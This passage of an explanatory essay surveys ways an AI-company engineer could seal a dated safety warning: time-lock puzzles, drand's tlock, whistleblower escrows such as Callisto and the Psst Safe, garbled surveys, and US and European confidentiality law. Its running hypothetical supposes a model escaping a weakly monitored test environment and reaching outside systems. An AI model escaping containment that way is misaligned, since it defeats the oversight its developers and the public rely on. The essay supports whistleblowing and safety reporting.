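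The difference in speed between machines is a worse problem for the engineer than the forecast. According to Gwern's survey, a custom-built chip might have solved LCS35 in about six days, roughly 200 times faster than Fabrot. At that ratio, a puzzle that takes a home computer ten months would take a custom chip a day and a half, and an AI company could afford the chip. If the engineer made the puzzle hard enough to take the custom chip ten months, a friend with a home computer would need more than 160 years.

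The friend would also like assurance that the puzzle contains something. Boneh and Naor object that the 1996 design gives no way to check that a puzzle will open on time. In their version, the author publishes a chain of values, g², g⁴, g¹⁶, g²⁵⁶ and so on, in which each exponent is the square of the one before, and proves that every link is correct without revealing the primes. Forty links reach a puzzle of about a trillion squarings, so the friend can check in moments a result that would take days or longer to compute. The proof guarantees that the squarings will produce the text the author committed to, but it can't show whether that text is a safety warning or gibberish.

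### Encrypting to a future round

Rivest and colleagues also sketched a method that relies on people. Several agents would each publish a new secret every hour. To lock a text, a user would split its key into shares and have each agent encrypt one share under a secret it would publish on the chosen date. The agents would store nothing for the user, and the key could still be recovered even if a few agents disappeared.

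A public service now does something close to this. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, has published random numbers at fixed intervals since 2019, using software called drand (short for "distributed randomness"). Gambling systems and blockchains use the numbers. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) shows how to use the service as a time lock without changing how it works.

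Each number the League publishes comes from a digital signature on a round number. Anyone can work out in advance which round will fall on which date, but nobody can produce that round's signature until the League's members do so together. tlock uses the round number as the key to encrypt a text and the signature as the key to decrypt it. With one round every three seconds, the engineer would choose a round about 8.8 million after the current one on 2 March. The engineer would encrypt the note on their own computer and send nothing to the League. On 31 December the League publishes that round's signature, as it would have done anyway, and anyone with the file can then read the note.

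The League's secret is a number s. The League publishes P = sG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, and nobody can feasibly compute s from P. The signature for round ρ is sH(ρ), where H converts the round number into another point. The scheme also uses a pairing, a function e that satisfies e(aX, bY) = e(X, Y)^(ab).

The engineer picks a random number r, computes e(P, H(ρ))^r, uses the result to mask the note's key, and attaches U = rG to the file. In December a reader uses the signature sH(ρ) to compute e(U, sH(ρ)). Both calculations give e(G, H(ρ))^(rs), so the reader can remove the mask. Before December the reader can't do either calculation, because the reader has neither the signature nor r.

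No member of the League holds s. Each computer in the network, called a node, holds a share of it, and in 2023 any 13 of the 23 nodes could sign together. The shares are like points on a curve whose starting height is s. Just as two points determine a straight line, 13 points determine this curve, but with only 12 points, s could still have any value. The nodes combine their partial signatures without ever assembling s.

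The engineer therefore has to trust that no 13 nodes will collude before December and that at least 13 will still be running then. drand's *Security Model* describes both failures. Attackers who control enough nodes can calculate every future signature, which would open every text locked with that network. If attackers knock 11 of the 23 nodes offline, signatures stop until the nodes return, and locked texts open late. Raising the threshold makes the first failure less likely but the second more likely.

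Counting nodes also overstates how many parties would have to collude. In March 2023 the League had 18 organisations running 21 nodes, according to drand (2023), and the threshold was 11 nodes. Some organisations ran more than one node, so eight organisations could have reached the threshold.

Faulty software can let an operator bypass the threshold. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a flaw, present from June 2024 to February 2025, that could have let a single rogue operator obtain the whole secret. The developers say that an attack would have been obvious and that nobody exploited the flaw on any major network.

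The worst failure so far came from a routine maintenance decision. The League launched fastnet, its first network suitable for time locks, on 1 March 2023. Within months, outside programmers noticed that its signatures departed slightly from a technical standard. The mistake didn't weaken security, but running a corrected network alongside the old one would have raised the load on the nodes by 90%, so the League voted to replace fastnet and shut it down. Romailler (2023) explained in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* that nobody would ever be able to decrypt a text locked to a date after the shutdown, because the members would delete their shares of the secret. The team couldn't warn the people affected because tlock's users don't have to identify themselves.

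The shutdown was first due in December 2023, and drand later gave users until 31 October 2024 to move. Someone who had locked a warning for five years in March 2023 would have had to notice the announcement and lock the original again. An author who had died or lost the original could not have done so.

Responsibility for the software has also changed hands. drand announced that Protocol Labs, which had looked after the project for four years, had spun the team off into a separate company called Randamu. Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, a page that tracks the project's funded work, lists maintenance through the last quarter of 2026. The service may well continue for many years, but a lock set for 2036 depends on organisations that have made no promise to the person who set it.

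### Keys in an operator's hands

In the simplest time lock, an operator holds the key and promises not to use it early. George's app for sealed predictions works this way. The user enters a public teaser, the prediction and a reveal date. The server encrypts the prediction with a fresh key, encrypts that key with a master key held in Amazon's cloud, and decrypts both automatically on the reveal date. Users can reread a sealed prediction but can't edit or delete it, because George wanted to stop people from sealing many guesses and removing the bad ones.

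George acknowledges that this requires trust. The server sees each prediction before encrypting it, and only George has the access needed to decrypt predictions early. Doing so would leave traces in the logs, but George also keeps those logs.

Before it seals a prediction, the app sends the text to OpenAI's moderation service, which screens it for harmful content. An OpenAI engineer who used the app to seal a warning about OpenAI would therefore send the warning to OpenAI first. Nothing suggests that anyone there would read it or connect it to the engineer, but few people would take that risk with a confidential note.

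The app's future also depends on George. If it doesn't catch on, George plans to close it to new users but still open existing predictions on their dates. Donations are meant to cover server costs. George considered timed-release encryption too immature to use, although the League's version, tlock, had been available on its main network since 2023. Using tlock inside the app would prevent George from opening predictions early, but the app would then rely on the League.

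Of the three, tlock looks best for the ten months the engineer needs. It opens close to the chosen time, no computer has to keep running in the meantime, and nobody can read the text beforehand. George's app is easier to use and would be adequate for a prediction with nothing confidential in it.

### Dates and events

The engineer might prefer the note to open when a model gets out of the test environment. None of these methods can do that unaided. Gwern's survey remarks that it is hard to imagine abstract mathematics detecting an assassination. It can't detect a security breach either, so somebody has to declare that one has happened.

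WikiLeaks relied on such people in 2010, when it released an encrypted "insurance file" that thousands of people downloaded. Most observers assumed that supporters held the key and would publish it if something happened to WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange. Gwern's survey points out that this guaranteed little, because any supporter with the key could have fallen out with WikiLeaks and published it early, and if only one person had it, that person could have lost it or decided to stay silent.

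Gailly and colleagues describe a partly automatic version, in which a network like the League would sign a sentence stating a condition only once that condition holds. Their example combines a round number with the number of tokens in a fund, both of which a program can check. "A model reached outside systems" is harder for a program to check. If a model sent one harmless request to a public website, the engineer might say this met the condition and the company might say it didn't. The League signs only round numbers, so the engineer would need a different network or a human judge.

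A time lock can be combined with a person's judgment. The engineer could encrypt the note so that only a certain journalist can read it, and then time-lock the result. Nobody could read the note before 31 December, and after that only the journalist could. Alternatively, the engineer could give the journalist a readable copy and time-lock another for the public. The journalist could then publish after an incident in September, and the public copy would still open in December if the journalist did nothing. This second arrangement suits the engineer's purpose better, but it discloses the note to the journalist in March.

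### When a note opens by itself

Gailly and colleagues observe that after the chosen time, even the person who encrypted a text can't prevent its decryption. This is useful for a forecast, because the engineer can't hide a bad one and the company has little to gain from pressing the engineer to hide a good one. Even if the two sides sign a settlement in August that requires silence, the copies in other people's hands will open. But nothing that happens between March and December can change when the lock opens.

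Suppose the company repairs the test environment in May. When the note opens in December, it describes a weakness that no longer exists, and a hurried reader may take it for a current warning. The engineer can reduce this risk by including the date and the system version in the text. The engineer can also lock a second note to the same round, reporting the repair, and send it to everyone who has the first, though some of them may have passed the first note on without the second.

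The outcome is much worse if the company has not repaired the weakness, because attackers can then read a description of it on a date that anyone could have known in advance. Security researchers often set a deadline for publishing a flaw, and both drand and Gailly and colleagues suggest time locks for this purpose. A researcher can extend an ordinary deadline if the repair is running late, but nobody can extend a time lock once copies of the note are in circulation.

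The engineer should therefore keep anything useful to attackers out of the part that opens automatically. With the Merkle tree described earlier, the engineer could time-lock only the paragraph with the forecast and keep control of the paragraph on the weakness. This makes the lock less effective, since the engineer could later refuse to reveal the rest of the note, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff.

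The engineer may also change their mind. Suppose they discover in June that the worrying log entry was a colleague's test. The drand project suggests that people could leave bitcoin to their heirs by time-locking the key to a wallet. An owner who changes their mind can move the coins before the date, and the heirs will unlock an empty wallet. Nobody can remove the contents of a sealed note this way. If the note names a colleague as careless, the accusation will come out in December along with any correction the engineer has managed to attach, so it is safer to leave names out when writing the note in March.

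Locking a second copy with another service protects against one operator closing, but it raises the risk of an early leak. Suppose two independent services each have a 10% chance of disappearing before the date and a 1% chance of releasing texts early. If an engineer locks a separate copy with each, the chance that neither copy opens falls to 1%, but the chance of an early leak rises to about 2%. If the engineer instead puts one lock inside the other, the chance of an early leak falls to one in 10,000, but the chance of losing the note rises to 19%. Separate copies are the better choice for a forecast that would cause little embarrassment if it leaked. An engineer worried about a leak might prefer the nested locks and keep a readable copy in case they fail to open.

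Encryption also becomes easier to break over time. An author can renew a timestamp before its hash function fails, but re-encrypting a record doesn't help once other people have copies, because they can keep the old file and wait for a way to break it. Gailly and colleagues acknowledge that a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster, could break tlock and expose everything locked with it. A sufficiently powerful one could also find the primes behind a time-lock puzzle. This risk is small over ten months, but someone who wants a record to stay closed for thirty years would do better to keep the encrypted file out of circulation and leave it with a person or institution that can re-encrypt it and destroy the old copy.

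## Leaving a record with a third party: escrow and matching reports

Unlike a time lock, a custodian can find out whether anyone else has sealed the same warning. Suppose three engineers notice the weak test environment in March, and none knows that the other two have noticed it. If each locks a note until 31 December, all three notes are still closed when a model gets out in September. If they had instead left the notes with one custodian, to be opened once two described the same problem, someone could have read them in the spring.

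The legal scholars Ayres and Unkovic (2012) set out the theory of such arrangements in *Information Escrows*. They define an information escrow as communication through an intermediary who passes the information on only to the recipients and under the conditions the depositor specified. Businesses already use escrows for software. A developer leaves a program's source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt. A Denver addiction clinic used an escrow as a threat, holding a patient's signed confession that it would mail if a random test found cocaine.

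The three engineers would benefit from the kind of escrow that Ayres and Unkovic call an allegation escrow. The agent holds a complaint and forwards it only when enough other people have complained about the same wrongdoer.

### Why nobody wants to go first

Ayres and Unkovic worked mainly on sexual harassment, where someone who comes forward alone takes all the retaliation and may not be believed. Some victims are also unsure whether what happened to them was harassment, and become more certain when they hear that others objected to the same behaviour. Economists compare such situations to penguins at the edge of an ice floe, each waiting for another to dive first in case there is a killer whale. An engineer who finds an odd log entry has the same two reasons to wait, because managers may turn hostile and the entry may mean nothing.

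With an allegation escrow, nobody has to be the first to come forward alone. Depositors don't know whether anyone has complained before them, but they know that their complaint won't be forwarded by itself. They also can't copy an earlier complaint they haven't seen, so matching details in two deposits are evidence that both are true.

The drawback is that some people who would have complained openly will use the escrow instead, and their complaints may never be released. Ayres and Unkovic simulated this for a university, using guesses collected informally from professors and students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow. With an escrow, 5% of those victims would use it instead, and so would 15% of the victims who would otherwise have stayed silent. If two matching complaints trigger a release, a harasser's average chance of being investigated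 rises from 27.3% to 31.2%, although nearly 75% of the escrowed complaints are never matched. If three are required, 97.1% are never matched, and investigations become slightly rarer than with no escrow.

The results also depend on how many victims would have complained without the escrow. If 70% would have complained directly, the escrow lowers the average chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%. It always lowers the chance that a harasser with a single victim is investigated, because that victim's deposit has no other deposit to match.

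For safety warnings, the employees who have noticed a particular danger are the equivalent of a harasser's victims. An escrow should help when several employees have noticed the danger and few would report it openly. It does harm when only one has noticed and would otherwise have told a manager. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors complain directly at any time, and the engineer should do so as well as depositing the note.

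Their examples of real escrows show that results depend heavily on who takes part. In 2004, 773 people at Yale entered 5,143 names into a system that revealed a crush only if it was mutual, and it matched 856 couples. Nebraska ran an escrow in which each side of a lawsuit could deposit a secret settlement offer. Litigants deposited 252 offers, and one case settled. The Yale students knew each other and named more than six people each on average, whereas a Nebraska litigant could match with only one opponent, who usually hadn't made an offer. An escrow for AI safety concerns would need many depositors from the same few companies.

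### Callisto

The longest-running allegation escrow in this field is Callisto, a US non-profit that holds reports of sexual assault. Its first system, Callisto Campus, let students write a time-stamped record and keep it private, send it to their college, or have the college notified only if another student named the same person. Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* covers institutions with 162,000 students. Students entered 30.1% of their completed records into matching and sent 13.7% to their colleges. Of the records entered into matching that year, 15% found a match, compared with 10% of all those entered since the launch in 2015.

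The report doesn't give the number of matches, so 15% could mean three records out of 20 or 30 out of 200. It also states that survivors who visited the site were six times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't. Much of that difference may exist because people who look up a reporting site are probably already thinking of reporting.

The current system, Callisto Vault, has been open to every US college since autumn 2023. A match now leads to a confidential talk with a counsellor about legal options, and Callisto shares nothing with the college. In a two-year pilot, 15% of entries matched. Dordulian Law Group's *Callisto*, an undated page on the firm's website, gives a much lower figure of about one in 40 survivors and doesn't name a source. Both could be right if the rate fell as the service spread from a few campuses to the whole country, but Callisto hasn't published the numbers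 needed to check this.

In Callisto, survivors identify the perpetrator by something unique, such as a phone number or a social media handle, and two people who type the same phone number almost certainly mean the same person. Matching would be harder in a safety escrow, because a weakness in a test environment has no such identifier and two engineers might describe it in completely different words.

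### The Psst Safe

The closest thing to Callisto for AI company employees is the Psst Safe. TIME reported that the non-profit Psst opened it in January 2025 for people in technology companies and government. Jennifer Gibson, a whistleblower lawyer who co-founded Psst, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network that the Safe was loosely modelled on Callisto's Vault (*New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*).

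Depositors describe their concern in detail, and Psst stores the description in encrypted form. They choose what happens next:

- Psst keeps the deposit encrypted unless it matches another one, and a lawyer then contacts the depositor.
- Psst's legal team reads the deposit immediately and gives advice, whether or not anything matches.
- The deposit stays entirely private, with a datestamp, in case the depositor wants to act later.

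Depositors waiting for a match can tag their deposits with the organisation, the department and the type of concern, and the legal team first compares these tags by hand. If two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check, then contacts each depositor separately to discuss legal options. Each depositor decides whether anyone besides the lawyer sees their deposit, and neither learns who the other is or what they wrote unless the other chooses to share it. If both agree, Psst puts them in touch, and they may go to a journalist, a regulator or a court together. This process does not settle whether making the deposit breaks a confidentiality agreement.

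The private option comes closest to a sealed record, but it has no trigger, and its date depends on Psst's own system. An engineer could fix the dating problem by also getting an outside timestamp for a hash of the note. Looking back on Psst's first year, GIJN reported that this option was not yet working, but the Safe's login page now offers it alongside the others.

In that first year, Psst received roughly 100 requests for support, including deposits from 55 employees in a test version of the Safe. Gibson said that most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and that the matching had found at least one employee with the same concerns as an anonymous colleague. Psst also helped Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, find an employment lawyer. Baig has sued Meta, alleging that it ignored serious security flaws. So far, the Safe has been more useful for reaching a lawyer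 than for finding a colleague, as expected when 55 depositors are spread across the whole technology industry and government and will rarely have seen the same thing.

### Matching without a human reader

The lawyers who match deposits by hand are able to read all of them. In 2025, Psst and Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab developed software that would take this ability away. Trapp, an engineer at the lab, describes the result, which is called the Rendezvous Protocol:

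1. The employee writes a report and tags it with a company and an issue. The Applied Social Media Lab gives "fraud" and "AI safety" as examples of issues.
2. The employee's own device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst, can decrypt it.
3. The device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations.
4. Each server waits until enough reports with the same company and issue tags have arrived. The recipient decides how many are enough.
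5. The servers then send their fragments to the recipient. When a quorum of them has done so, the recipient's device puts the encrypted reports back together and decrypts them.

The quorum works like the League of Entropy's threshold for signing. Suppose there are five servers and any three fragments are enough to rebuild a report. If one server releases its fragment early, nobody learns anything, and if two go offline, the other three can still deliver the report. Three dishonest servers could rebuild only the encrypted report, since Psst would hold the key. Psst couldn't read the report before it matched unless three servers gave it their fragments, whereas in the present Safe one lawyer with the key can read it alone.

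The lab also considered running the matching inside a sealed-off part of a computer's processor, which even the machine's owner can't inspect. Users would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Trapp notes that some manufacturers' products have had security flaws.

False reports could set off a release too, so the servers need a way to check that a report comes from inside the company. The lab built prototypes that let people prove a link to an employer without giving their names. Trapp acknowledges that none of the methods suits everyone and that an outsider could occasionally pass as an employee. An anonymous check also has to stop one employee from posing as two, or a single person could trigger a release.

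All of this is still a prototype. The code is public, and a white paper explains how an organisation like Psst could use it. According to the Safe's login page, matching is done by hand, and the next version will do it automatically.

In the protocol, the recipient sets one trigger for everybody. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes a similar system in which a group of independent parties holds the reports, only a majority of them can open one early, and each depositor chooses a personal trigger. A nervous engineer might choose to require four matching reports, for example. But Ayres and Unkovic show that personal triggers can be confusing. Suppose five people deposit in turn and choose triggers of 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4. The third person was willing to proceed with one other, but nothing opens when the fourth deposit arrives, because the others require more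 reports. The fifth deposit opens four of the reports and leaves the one with a trigger of 99 closed. Ayres and Unkovic prefer a trigger of two for everyone.

### Pledges that wait for signatures

The 2026 proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the same kind of trigger to a pledge. Researchers would sign a pledge to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of every leading AI company also signed. The proposal does not set N or K. Its draft list of leading companies has seven entries, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would verify signers' employment and keep their names secret until the condition was met, but it would publish a running count for each company under labels such as "Org. A".

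The pledge avoids the problem of matching because everyone signs the same text, but this also means it can't record what anybody knew. A thousand signatures would show that many researchers were worried enough to risk their jobs, but not what any of them knew about a test environment. The trigger is also much harder to reach than Psst's. With an N of 50, every name would stay secret if 500 people signed at each of six companies but only three signed at the seventh.

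Nobody has set the scheme up. Its author had no way to verify employment without alerting employers, and expects many researchers to fear losing their pay, jobs or visas.

Ayres and Unkovic also favour publishing the number of deposits for large employers, at fixed times so that a new deposit is harder to link to a recent event. This practice is worth copying. A safety escrow could announce that it held nine unopened warnings from employees of one company without revealing any of them. It would have to avoid publishing counts for small teams, because an increase from zero to one could point to a particular person.

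### Answers that nobody can hold against the speaker

Escrows rest on the assumption that people will report more if they feel less exposed. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023) tested this assumption with a different method at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by their direct supervisors. As they explain on VoxDev, they randomly assigned workers to answer either directly or with what they call "hard garbling".

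Under hard garbling, a survey automatically records a fixed share of "no" answers as "yes" (Heath, *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, slides, 2024). A supervisor who saw a "yes" beside a worker's name couldn't tell whether the worker gave that answer or the survey changed it. If 60 of 1,000 workers say yes and the survey changes one in five of the 940 "no" answers, it adds 188 false complaints to the 60 real ones, for a total of 248. Researchers who know the one-in-five rule can calculate that 60 are real, but not which 60.

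Compared with direct questioning, garbling raised the share of workers who reported physical harassment by 290%, from 1.5% to roughly 5.9%. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8% to roughly 6.7%, and reports of threats rose by 45%, from 9.9% to roughly 14.4%. In the same experiment, Boudreau and colleagues found that neither leaving workers' teams out of the data nor extra effort by interviewers to build rapport significantly increased reporting.

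This is strong evidence that fear suppresses reports, and that an internal survey that finds no problems proves little if employees had to answer it openly. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI companies, whose engineers earn far more and can find other jobs more easily, though they may also have more to lose. Garbling works only on yes-or-no questions. An AI company could use it to ask staff whether they had seen a model tested without proper monitoring, but it couldn't garble the engineer's note without destroying the details that make it useful.

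Garbling also needs large groups. In a team of 20 with nothing to report, turning one "no" in five into "yes" produces four complaints on average. If one engineer has a real concern, the average rises only to 4.8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that victims were often isolated within their teams, so an escrow that waited for a second complaint about the same supervisor would have missed many of them.

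### False matches and lone warnings

"AI safety" is a broad tag. One employee might use it for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, and another for a concern about the test environment. If both work for the same company, the Rendezvous Protocol would treat their reports as a match and open them, although neither report supports the other. In the present Safe, a lawyer would notice the mistake, but only after decrypting both reports. The harm is limited in either case because the reports reach a lawyer and not the public, but each employee agreed to let someone read the report only if a colleague had the same concern.

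Narrower tags cause the opposite problem, because the engineer might choose "test environment" while a colleague chooses "monitoring" or "cybersecurity" for the same weakness. Suppose seven colleagues know about it and each has a 15% chance of making a deposit, the share that Ayres and Unkovic assumed for silent victims. The chance that at least one of them deposits is 68%. If half of those who deposit choose a different tag, the chance of a match falls to 42%. Separate tags for the system and the type of failure would help, and so would software that compares the texts themselves. Gibson has sketched a version of the Safe in which a closed language model would compare the texts, so that no person reads a deposit until it matches.

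A manager who suspected that the engineer had made a deposit could also file a similar report to see whether it produced a match. To discourage this, Ayres and Unkovic would bar depositors from withdrawing a report for a year or two and let the escrow agent reject reports made in bad faith. Psst's rule that depositors learn nothing about each other without consent is a stronger safeguard, since the manager would hear from a lawyer but would not get the engineer's name. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes a protocol that can trace false accusations to whoever made them, but honest employees might hesitate to use a system that can identify them.

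Even a genuine match can be weaker evidence than it looks. Two students who accuse the same professor are usually describing separate events, but two engineers who warn about the same test environment may have misread the same log in the same way, or talked about it before writing. Their agreement shows that the worry was shared, which matters if the company later claims that nobody had raised it. It does less to show that they were right, so readers should check whether matching notes draw on different evidence.

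A matching escrow works worst for a specialist who is right about a danger nobody else has noticed. Such dangers are among those a warning system most needs to catch. Even if two colleagues know about the weakness, the same 15% assumption gives the engineer only a 28% chance of a match. Ayres and Unkovic also worry that once matching is common, authorities may take a single complaint less seriously than before.

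Their partial remedy lets depositors lower their own trigger to one at any time. For the engineer, a better rule would be to open the note on the second matching report or on 31 December, whichever comes first. A match could then open the note early, but the lack of one could not keep it sealed past that date. The engineer would give up the assurance of not being the only one to report, and might therefore leave their name off the public copy.

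Long waits are also unfair to the people a note criticises. The engineer's account was fixed in March, but the manager who approved the test environment has to remember in October, or years later, why it seemed safe. Ayres and Unkovic suggest that people who expect an accusation also deposit their own account. A manager who sealed the reasons for the decision in March would have a much better answer than one who reconstructed them after the incident.

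### What a court could make a custodian hand over

A company that learned of the engineer's deposit might ask a court to order its release. TIME points out that one of Psst's lawyers has access to the decryption key, and that an adversary could sue Psst to get it. Psst would need money to fight such a suit. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that Psst had five employees and a network of outside lawyers in August 2025.

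Psst's main defence is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers made to get legal advice. Depositors who want a lawyer to contact them, immediately or after a match, must therefore confirm that they are seeking legal advice. Callisto also relied on this privilege. Anjana Rajan, its technology chief in 2019, said it had structured its counsellors' work so that their conversations with survivors would be privileged.

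Privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so the company's lawyers could still ask the engineer under oath what they knew in March. Giving a lawyer an existing document doesn't make it privileged either, so a note that the engineer wrote as future evidence and then uploaded may have weaker protection than a description written to get advice. It is unclear how a court would treat a deposit that asks for advice only if a stranger agrees. The private option seems to have the weakest claim to privilege, because it doesn't require the depositor to seek advice. Gibson concedes that privilege protects only against opponents who respect the law.

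Other custodians offer less protection. A friend cannot claim privilege, and Trapp notes that a court may order a journalist to name a source.

A deposit is better protected if its custodian can't read it. Under the Rendezvous Protocol, an order against Psst alone would produce a key but no text. The company would also need orders against a quorum of the server operators, which would be slow to get if the operators were in different countries. But the servers have to sort reports by tag, so an order against their operators might still reveal that somebody at the company had filed a report about AI safety.

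None of this stops the company from demanding the note from the engineer in a lawsuit, whichever of them sues. Leaving the only copy with a custodian wouldn't help much, because US courts generally require people to produce documents they have a right to get back from someone else. That rule might not apply if the engineer had no right to retrieve the note, but then the engineer couldn't count on having it in October.

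## What confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law let an employee seal

Before sealing the note, the engineer has to ask whether doing so would break a promise to the company. Confidentiality agreements, also known as non-disclosure agreements or NDAs, differ from company to company, but those common among technology companies in California contain three promises:

- The employee will not disclose confidential information to outsiders without permission.
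- The employee will not use it except for the company's benefit.
- On leaving, the employee will return every document that contains it, including personal notes, and will not recreate any of them.

These forms treat nearly anything non-public as confidential, and most also give the company ownership of what the employee writes as part of the job. So if an employee is paid to examine a test environment, the company could claim to own a note they write about it.

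LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that US law generally lets competent adults sign away any right unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Courts sometimes use that exception to refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee can't be sure in advance that a court will do so.

Trade-secret law applies even without a contract, but it covers less. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. A method for training models easily qualifies, but a flaw in a test environment might not. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue people who improperly acquire, disclose or use a secret, but not people who merely keep one they learned legitimately. Copying a trade secret without permission can be a federal crime, but only if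 the copier means to benefit someone other than the owner economically and intends or knows that the owner will be harmed. An engineer who seals a warning is unlikely to meet those conditions, so the contract is usually the greater legal risk.

### Four acts that the law may treat differently

The engineer could write a note from memory, copy company documents, publish a hash, or give a text to someone else. In the table below, "arguable" means a typical agreement's wording gives the company a case, but no court seems to have settled the point.

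| Act | Disclosure? | Use? | Retention? | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a note from memory and keeping it | No | Arguable | Arguable, especially after leaving the job | Mostly inference |
| Copying company documents | Not until someone else sees them | Arguable | Yes | Many court decisions |
| Publishing only a hash made with a nonce | Probably not | Arguable, but weak | Not the hash itself | Inference |
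| Giving a custodian an encrypted text without the key | Probably not until someone can read it | Arguable | Arguable | Inference |
| Giving a lawyer or custodian a readable text | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | A statute protects some disclosures to lawyers |

Writing from memory is safer than copying, but the agreement still covers the information. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), an employee of a pension firm started a competing business and approached his old employer's clients, whose names he had memorised. Ohio's Supreme Court held that a memorised client list can be a trade secret just as a written one can. The engineer isn't using the information to compete, as that employee was, but the company could still say that a description of its test environment is confidential even when written from memory. The 30% estimate is different, because it is the engineer's own opinion.

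The promise to return documents causes the most trouble for a private note. If the note contains confidential details, the engineer may have to hand it over when they leave the company, and would then have nothing to check against the published hash. The engineer can avoid this by leaving out anything the company could demand back.

No court seems to have decided whether publishing a hash discloses the text behind it. The engineer has the better argument, because a hash made with a long random nonce reveals nothing about the text. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that hashing an email address or phone number doesn't make it anonymous, because the hash can still single out the same person wherever it appears. That reasoning doesn't apply to a hash made with a secret nonce used only once.

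The company might instead argue that the engineer used confidential information for a private purpose by hashing it. This argument seems weak, since the company would struggle to show that it lost anything. A public caption such as "I have sealed a warning about my employer" could be riskier than the hash, because it reveals that an employee is worried, and a company could call that a disclosure or a disparaging remark. The engineer can avoid this problem by sending only the hash to a timestamping service.

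Giving away an encrypted text is harder to classify. Since 2020, the State Department's export rules have not treated sending unclassified technical data abroad as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end, doesn't give foreigners the key and meets certain other conditions. The engineer's lawyer could argue by analogy that a confidentiality agreement should work the same way, but a court reading a private contract would not have to follow an export rule. The contract might also forbid "transferring" or "removing" information, and giving away an encrypted file arguably does both.

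A time lock weakens the engineer's position further. An engineer who posts a file in March that anyone will be able to read on 31 December has arranged a disclosure with a ten-month delay. An employee bound by an NDA should therefore time-lock only a text they would be willing to publish. If they publish only a hash of the text, they can decide later whether to disclose it.

Giving a readable text to a friend, a journalist or a prediction website is plainly a disclosure, even if the recipient promises to keep it sealed. A lawyer is a better recipient because lawyers must keep clients' secrets. A court is also unlikely to punish an employee for asking a lawyer what a contract allows, though this too is an inference. Congress has written a narrower protection into law.

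### Where the agreements stop

The Defend Trade Secrets Act added an immunity for some disclosures of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). Under the conditions LawAI quotes, the person must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to an attorney, and must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal.

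The engineer's note would often fail the second condition, because a 30% chance of a future breach isn't a violation. It might qualify if the engineer suspected that the company was breaking its own published safety framework, which California law requires large AI developers to follow. Even then, a note written partly to prove the engineer right in October was arguably not written "solely" to report or investigate the suspected violation. The engineer could instead write two documents, one asking a lawyer about the suspected violation and the other recording the forecast.

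The immunity has two further gaps. The statute protects people from liability under trade-secret law but doesn't mention breach of contract. It also protects disclosing a secret but doesn't mention taking one, and it expressly doesn't protect unlawful access to material. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a manager at an insurance company had taken boxes of documents from the office and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim at the outset because it had no evidence yet of what the documents contained or whether he had used them for any other purpose. He would have to prove that he met the conditions for immunity.

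Companies are supposed to mention this immunity in any agreement with employees or contractors that covers confidential information. A company that leaves it out can still sue, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the federal act. An engineer can check the agreement for this notice, though its presence is weak evidence of how the company would react to a sealed note.

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss their interviews without the legal department's approval, though the SEC knew of no case in which the form had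 kept anyone from contacting it. The SEC has also enforced the rule against privately held companies.

The rule would help an engineer who tells the agency that the company misled investors about its testing. It does not protect a note kept in a drawer or given to a custodian, because neither involves communicating with the agency.

Non-disparagement clauses forbid criticism, including criticism based on public facts. Nobody else can read a sealed note, so the engineer risks breaching such a clause when they open it. In California, employment and separation agreements may not use these clauses to stop people from discussing workplace conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. This protection doesn't cover conduct that is dangerous but legal. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, ruled that a hospital broke the law just by offering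 departing staff broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. That decision doesn't protect supervisors, and the board often reverses itself when its membership changes.

European rules give somewhat more protection to an employee of, say, Google DeepMind in London. In Britain, a contract term is void if it would prevent a worker from making a disclosure that whistleblower law protects. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive exempts people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, and it doesn't limit this exception to reports made to officials or lawyers. Both rules apply to disclosures, so neither gives a worker a general right to keep confidential material at home.

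### Employees who took documents

An employee who expects the company to deny everything may want to seal copies of company documents with the warning as proof. US courts have often dealt with such copying, mostly in discrimination or fraud cases. They usually weigh the circumstances rather than allow or forbid it outright.

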